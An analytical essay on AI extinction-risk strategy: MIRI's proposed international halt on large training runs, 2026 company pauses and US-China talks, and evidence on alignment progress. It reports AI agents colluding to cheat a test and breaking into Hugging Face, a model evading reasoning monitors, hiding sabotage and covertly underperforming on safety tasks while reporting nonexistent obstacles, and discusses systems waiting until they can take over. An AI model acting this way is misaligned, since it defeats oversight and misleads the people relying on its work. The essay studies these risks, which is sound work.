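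In 2023 MIRI made an international halt its main objective. Its leaders had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and they were surprised by how seriously outsiders took the danger. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum later that year, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

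MIRI still thought such policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. This judgement about marginal value is sound if the comparison is right. The evidence for it was thin, because we can't learn much from magazine readers and a polite hearing in the Senate about whether governments will give up a valuable technology. One person at MIRI disagreed. They expected little regulatory success within three years and argued that MIRI would do more good by giving regulators technical evidence. A commenter feared that MIRI would fail at politics and also put people off research.

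If governments weren't ready for a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

### What a halt would involve

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and, Kraus reports, to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on agreements against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

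The most detailed version comes from MIRI's own staff. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagine a coalition led by the United States and China with three main restrictions:

- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
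- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- **Research.** Nobody may work on better algorithms for general AI, or on anything that would make the agreement harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars are exempt.

The training limit is about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train another of that size.

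Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would work inside data centres, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant controls for the chips. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview the people capable of doing the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally other measures to disrupt their projects.

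The halt would last until building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have had years of success solving problems and agree on which methods work. The October 2025 superintelligence statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, also sets conditions for ending a prohibition, but it doesn't explain how to enforce the ban or who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

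In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory proposes a milder option, a treaty under which countries pause only when government AI safety institutes find the risk unacceptable. This would be easier to sign, but it relies on the institutes noticing the danger in time. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities. Once such a system exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors.

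That objection also applies to their own plan, which they thought would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies. An agreement starting now might have to restrict the use of some existing models, which would require far more intrusive monitoring.

### Objections to a halt

Rival states are the most obvious difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They think the two powers together could persuade or pressure almost everyone else to join. That is plausible, since the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15 percent, according to The Korea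 Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Getting the two to agree is harder, because each would have to believe both that superintelligence is too dangerous to build and that the other isn't secretly building it.

How much hidden chips matter depends on how many there are. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. If a secret project kept its chips busy half the time, it would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations with 16 of them, and 12 days with a thousand. Inspectors could therefore tolerate missing small clusters, but they would need to find a warehouse full of AI chips, which uses enough electricity to be hard to hide.

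Better algorithms would change this. According to the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. After three years, 16 chips could do in about 27 days what would take them two years now. A single discovery can also lower that number sharply, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

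The research ban is therefore essential to the plan, but it is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper and researchers can work on one without using monitored chips. Scher and colleagues also concede that their agreement would fail if an entirely different approach to AI succeeded with few chips. They intend the ban to stop dangerous research altogether, but it is more plausible that it would slow the research a great deal.

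A halt would also delay the benefits of more advanced AI. MIRI itself thinks it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 600 million more deaths, and a halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by about seven percentage points to make up for them. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might hesitate to support one. But hardly anyone expects AI to abolish death at once, so the loss from a delay is probably much smaller, and the calculation leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent.

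Some people fear that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse, since one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Their comparison is fair only if the halt works, because if it fails, people could end up with both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

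The objection closest to the original problem is that a delay is pointless if nobody finds a method in the meantime. One commenter on MIRI's strategy wrote that if alignment is hopeless, a temporary pause "only delays the inevitable doom". Another replied that the pause should therefore last indefinitely.

The earlier model of unknown difficulty gives a rough estimate of how much a halt might help. Suppose alignment takes between 10,000 and 10 million researcher-years in total, of which 10,000 are already done, and 3,000 people work on it throughout the halt. The chance that they solve it would be 13 percent after five years and 40 percent after 50. A long halt is much better than a short one but much harder to keep. The AI Futures Project gives the agreement in its own plan a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. At that rate, the agreement would have about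 a 4 percent chance of lasting 50 years intact.

A halt might slow alignment research, because researchers would have no new frontier systems to study and the halt might forbid some of their work. Or it might speed that research up, if the people who now make AI more capable switched to it. Soares and Yudkowsky would use the time to enhance human cognition, perhaps by copying minds into computers. Critics replied that this technology is decades away and that even a kind person, given superhuman abilities, might destroy everyone else by accident.

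### What governments and companies did in 2026

It is hard for one company to stop alone, because if its rivals continue, it gives up the profits and removes only part of the risk. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

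In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked for help with this problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with 1,386 signatories, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter asks for the means to slow development but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

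The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would support a ban.

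OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, announced in August, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which resumed on 28 August. In September the company paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that it also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

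These pauses show that a company will sometimes give up time and revenue when its own tests or accidents alarm it. But OpenAI chose what to stop and when to resume, and its competitors could continue. An enforced halt would bind everyone, inspectors would check compliance, and it would last until the reasons for it had gone. A company's pause also adds very little research time. Even if two weeks at OpenAI delayed superintelligence by two weeks everywhere, 3,000 researchers would do only about 115 researcher-years of extra work. In the model above, that adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment.

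In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* lists his three steps: independent safety reviewers inside the companies, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. MIRI's draft begins with an agreement between the United States and China, which Amodei leaves until last. His order is easier to start, but it delays the agreement that a lasting slowdown depends on.

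The companies also have strong reasons not to follow through. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks such incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Common standards also hardly exist yet. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for when a model requires extra caution, but share no benchmark.

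President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Unless he changes his mind, his administration won't lead a halt. The two countries did agree that same month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but China's description of it doesn't suggest an interest in slowing down either (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

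Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the US-China dialogue on AI in November, before a summit in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two governments wanted to avoid misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that they had already agreed to set up a direct channel for such warnings.

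None of these aims would limit what anyone may build, but they resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, which begins with confidence-building and transparency because arms-control agreements have usually developed that way. The United States and China also had a small success in November 2024, when they agreed that they shouldn't hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. An agreement to let each country's inspectors count the other's AI chips would be much stronger evidence that a halt is feasible, but Bessent's list includes nothing comparable.

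## Evidence on whether safety work makes progress

Unless governments agree to stop companies from building a superintelligence, preventing a catastrophe will depend heavily on technical safety research. Showing that this research is tractable would require measuring how much each additional unit of work reduces the risk, which examples of successful research don't do.

### What researchers can measure

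Nobody can count how many extinctions a research programme has prevented. Researchers count how often AI models misbehave in tests instead, which leaves two ratios to estimate:

fall in risk per unit of work = (improvement in tests ÷ unit of work) × (fall in risk ÷ improvement in tests)

AI companies have published figures relevant to how much a given amount of work improves test results, but how much those improvements reduce the risk is mostly guesswork. Suppose ten researchers spend a year halving the rate at which a model lies in tests. They may have cut the risk substantially if the same fault would cause a takeover, but they may not have cut it at all if the danger comes from a system that behaves perfectly in tests.

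Anthropic says that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging" and describes its own audits as proxies for real-world misalignment. Its experiments can show that researchers are able to change how models behave, but it takes a further argument to conclude that these changes make extinction less likely.

### Training known faults out of models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research how to correct ten known faults in small models. The faults included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, seeking power and helping with harmful requests.

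Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. They were not allowed to train the model to imitate a better-behaved one, and a separate copy of Claude read their code and rejected any method that used test data. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

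They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Training that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60 to 90 percent closes 75 percent of the gap to 100 percent. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Scores of 90, 90 and 10 percent have an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent, so an agent couldn't do well by correcting the fault in some tests and ignoring it in others.

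The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked with only one test per fault, their improvements didn't carry over to new tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the ten faults from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. On all seven faults, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea improved the scores without harming the model's other abilities.

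The comparison favours the agents because they tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, which partly rewards luck. The human researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six researchers' ideas closed 20 percent on average. However, the agents' best method scored only 20 percent higher than the best human idea.

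Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, so a two-day search by five of them cost at most about $1,000, not counting the chips. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap on the same ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, had closed 72 percent.

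Extra work produces quick and measurable improvement on faults that people can define and test. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because they are measurable. They didn't check whether the gains would last through the extensive further training that companies give models on other tasks. Their agents also couldn't work on faults that no one has written a test for because they are too rare or too new.

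Human researchers are still finding new methods too. In November, Booth (2026) reported in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* on a promising change to training that discourages models from cheating.

Newer commercial models have also improved in some respects. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

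### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI reported in the same document that Astra was harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring systems check that reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra has more control over what it writes there than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes hide sabotage.

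OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. But less effective monitoring makes the drop in flags harder to interpret. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 90 cases, while a newer one misbehaves 60 times and the monitors catch 45. The number of flags has halved, but the number of undetected cases has risen from 10 to 15. These figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily check how close they are to the real ones.

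Astra also uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. If companies adopt designs that stop a safety method from working, safety researchers can end up further behind despite years of good work.

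HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of an OpenAI post, reports that more capable models recognise more often that someone is testing them. This has also made tests less reliable, since a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently with a customer. Training could therefore improve a model's test results partly by making it better at noticing tests.

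### What the July 2026 break-in revealed

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it.

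OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The company found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. At the same time, some researchers were training such faults out of models.

OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have limited the damage, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. In later experiments, the instructions and software used with ChatGPT for ordinary customers could cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running them. METR and Redwood couldn't check this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation.

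One OpenAI team had also noticed unauthorised messages and internet access earlier, in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. The incident is evidence that a company can fail to use methods it already has, much as the British navy did with lemon juice.

When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found misalignment of a severity that its pre-release audits had given no warning of. It also found that a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, and it thinks newer training methods are responsible. This is evidence of progress on one fault, though Anthropic's tests can miss serious ones.

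### Evidence before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for the company and the rest of the industry. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that making a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear power station would be difficult.

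By 18 November OpenAI had introduced its own safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company said it relies heavily on isolating its models during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

Such a rule could make safety research useful even when it fails. At present, a team may spend a year looking for evidence that a model is safe, find none, and change nothing. If training couldn't continue without that evidence, the team's failure to find it would delay a dangerous system. How much the rule helps depends on who judges the evidence, which for now is OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board.

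### Why a method may have to work the first time

All this evidence comes from systems that people could still stop. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success with such systems says little about a superintelligence:

1. Researchers can safely test alignment methods only on systems too weak to take over.
2. If development continues, someone will eventually run a system strong enough to take over.
3. That system will differ from every earlier one in a way that matters, because it will have abilities and opportunities that the others lacked.
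4. If the method fails on that system, nobody will survive, or remain in control, to correct the mistake.
5. So the method has to work the first time, in conditions that nobody could test.

Engineers have run into the difficulty in step 3 with much simpler machines. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance system reused software that had worked well on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster and produced a number too large for the software to handle. Engineers corrected the fault, and the Ariane 5 stayed in service until 2023, but with a superintelligence they might not get a second attempt.

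An AI system can also behave well because it has no opportunity to gain from behaving badly. A cashier who has never stolen from a till with $200 in it may be honest, or may be waiting until it holds $2 million. Watching the cashier for another year with $200 in the till won't show which is true.

The argument is strong on steps 1 and 4. Step 3 establishes that the strong system will differ from the weak ones, but a method can still work despite a difference. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a system able to take over responds to a training method much as weaker systems do. The method has a 90 percent chance of working if it does and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If researchers raise the 90 percent to 99 by perfecting the method on weaker systems, they add 4.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success.

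Someone who puts the chance of a similar response at only 5 percent should expect the same research to add 0.45 points, which is a tenth as much but still very large when human survival is at stake. Only someone almost certain that the results won't carry over can conclude that tests on weaker systems are worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly that certain, but their argument alone doesn't justify it.

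### Whether gradual progress helps

If AI improves in small steps, the first system able to take over will be only slightly stronger than one that developers have already studied. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan built on this idea, in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was an early trial of one such step.

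Even if each step is small, alignment has to carry over many times. Suppose it takes 20 generations to get from present systems to superintelligence, and each has an independent 98 percent chance of inheriting alignment from the one before. The chance that all 20 inherit it is 67 percent. But developers can recover from an early failure, as they did in July. If only failures in the last five steps are irreversible, the chance of avoiding one is 90 percent.

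Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a smooth rise in ability may still produce a sudden change in behaviour. A system that has been cooperating because it would lose a fight may stop once it expects to win, even if it is only slightly more capable than its predecessor.

Recent models also give some reason to doubt that alignment carries over smoothly from one generation to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, deceived users more than GPT-6 Astra did, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI has also warned that the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough for trusting a more capable successor. Moving gradually helps people notice or expect such problems, as they did in these cases, but they would lose much of that advantage if new generations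 arrived faster than anyone could test them.

### Learning from partial failures

Another reply is that people will see many smaller failures before a fatal one. After the July incident, OpenAI began requiring monitors on all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic added a test of whether a model will break the rules when a task has no permitted solution.

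OpenAI also tested new safeguards on a model built for long tasks by replaying situations in which it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is useful evidence that people can learn from mistakes, though the test used a small set of failures that OpenAI already knew about. The company expects that future incidents may not resemble the one in July.

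Bowkis and colleagues, of the British government's AI Security Institute, accept that trial and error has corrected most of science's mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea because of experiments by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and, later, Einstein's theory of relativity. Decades of belief in the aether killed nobody, but a mistaken belief that a superintelligence is aligned could kill everyone before an experiment exposes it.

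How much people learn from partial failures depends on which kind of failure comes first. The July agents left a great deal of evidence, and METR and Redwood found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When systems misbehave this openly, researchers can see what to correct. A system that waits to misbehave until it can win would provide no such warnings, and developers might mistakenly conclude that their safety work had succeeded.

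### AI systems as safety researchers

The most ambitious reply is that AI systems will do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI planned for this in 2023, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether models that help build their successors can also speed up alignment work. In a related experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones, which is a small-scale version of humans supervising a superintelligence.

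If this works, it could change the estimates of tractability more than any single discovery. In the earlier example of a halt, 3,000 human researchers had a 13 percent chance of solving alignment in five years. If AI agents added the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years over those five years, the chance would rise to about 37 percent.

That calculation assumes that agents can do every part of the work. If a tenth of it requires human judgement, even unlimited help with the rest can speed up the research at most tenfold. Chen and colleagues also expect the work to slow as it moves to harder faults, because some may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes. AI companies can often get quicker feedback when they try to make models more capable, so automation might speed up that work more than safety research.

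### Whether people can trust the helpers

An AI system that isn't aligned may do poor safety research on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a possible example that OpenAI found in Astra. On safety tasks, the model sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, which they described either as work on AI capabilities or as safety research. Astra met about 16 percent of the hidden marking criteria under the first description and about 10 percent under the second.

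The researchers have no evidence that this was a strategy. They think Astra may find such tasks suspicious but prefer not to refuse openly. The gap grew by half when they told it to be careful. Whatever the reason, a model that does a third less on safety work than on capabilities work would speed up capabilities more than safety. Astra's written reasoning mostly contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Soares took the result as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models and should back off.

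Chen and colleagues found fewer problems, confirming cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents produced, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, and none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so this rate may not apply to a system that is.

AI agents that do alignment research honestly could still mislead people. Bowkis and colleagues point out that much of this research involves questions that people judge unreliably, such as whether good behaviour in one experiment is evidence of how a much stronger system would behave. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to check for, such as giving a test a file name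 that reveals its purpose to the model taking it.

Large amounts of research by AI could also make people overconfident. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 20 percent. Copies of one model are especially likely to produce papers that rely on the same assumption, because they have the same training and the same blind spots.

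The successes that Chen and colleagues report don't answer this objection, because their agents worked on problems where a test could show whether a fix had worked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to study the harder problems. Researchers could give agents questions that people first answered after the agents' training cutoff, so a correct answer exists but the agents can't have read it. They could also give non-experts different kinds of help in judging research and compare their verdicts with those of experts. Both are lines of attack in Hamming's sense, since people can start on them now. Neither would fully settle whether people can check research on a superintelligence when no human expert can follow that research.
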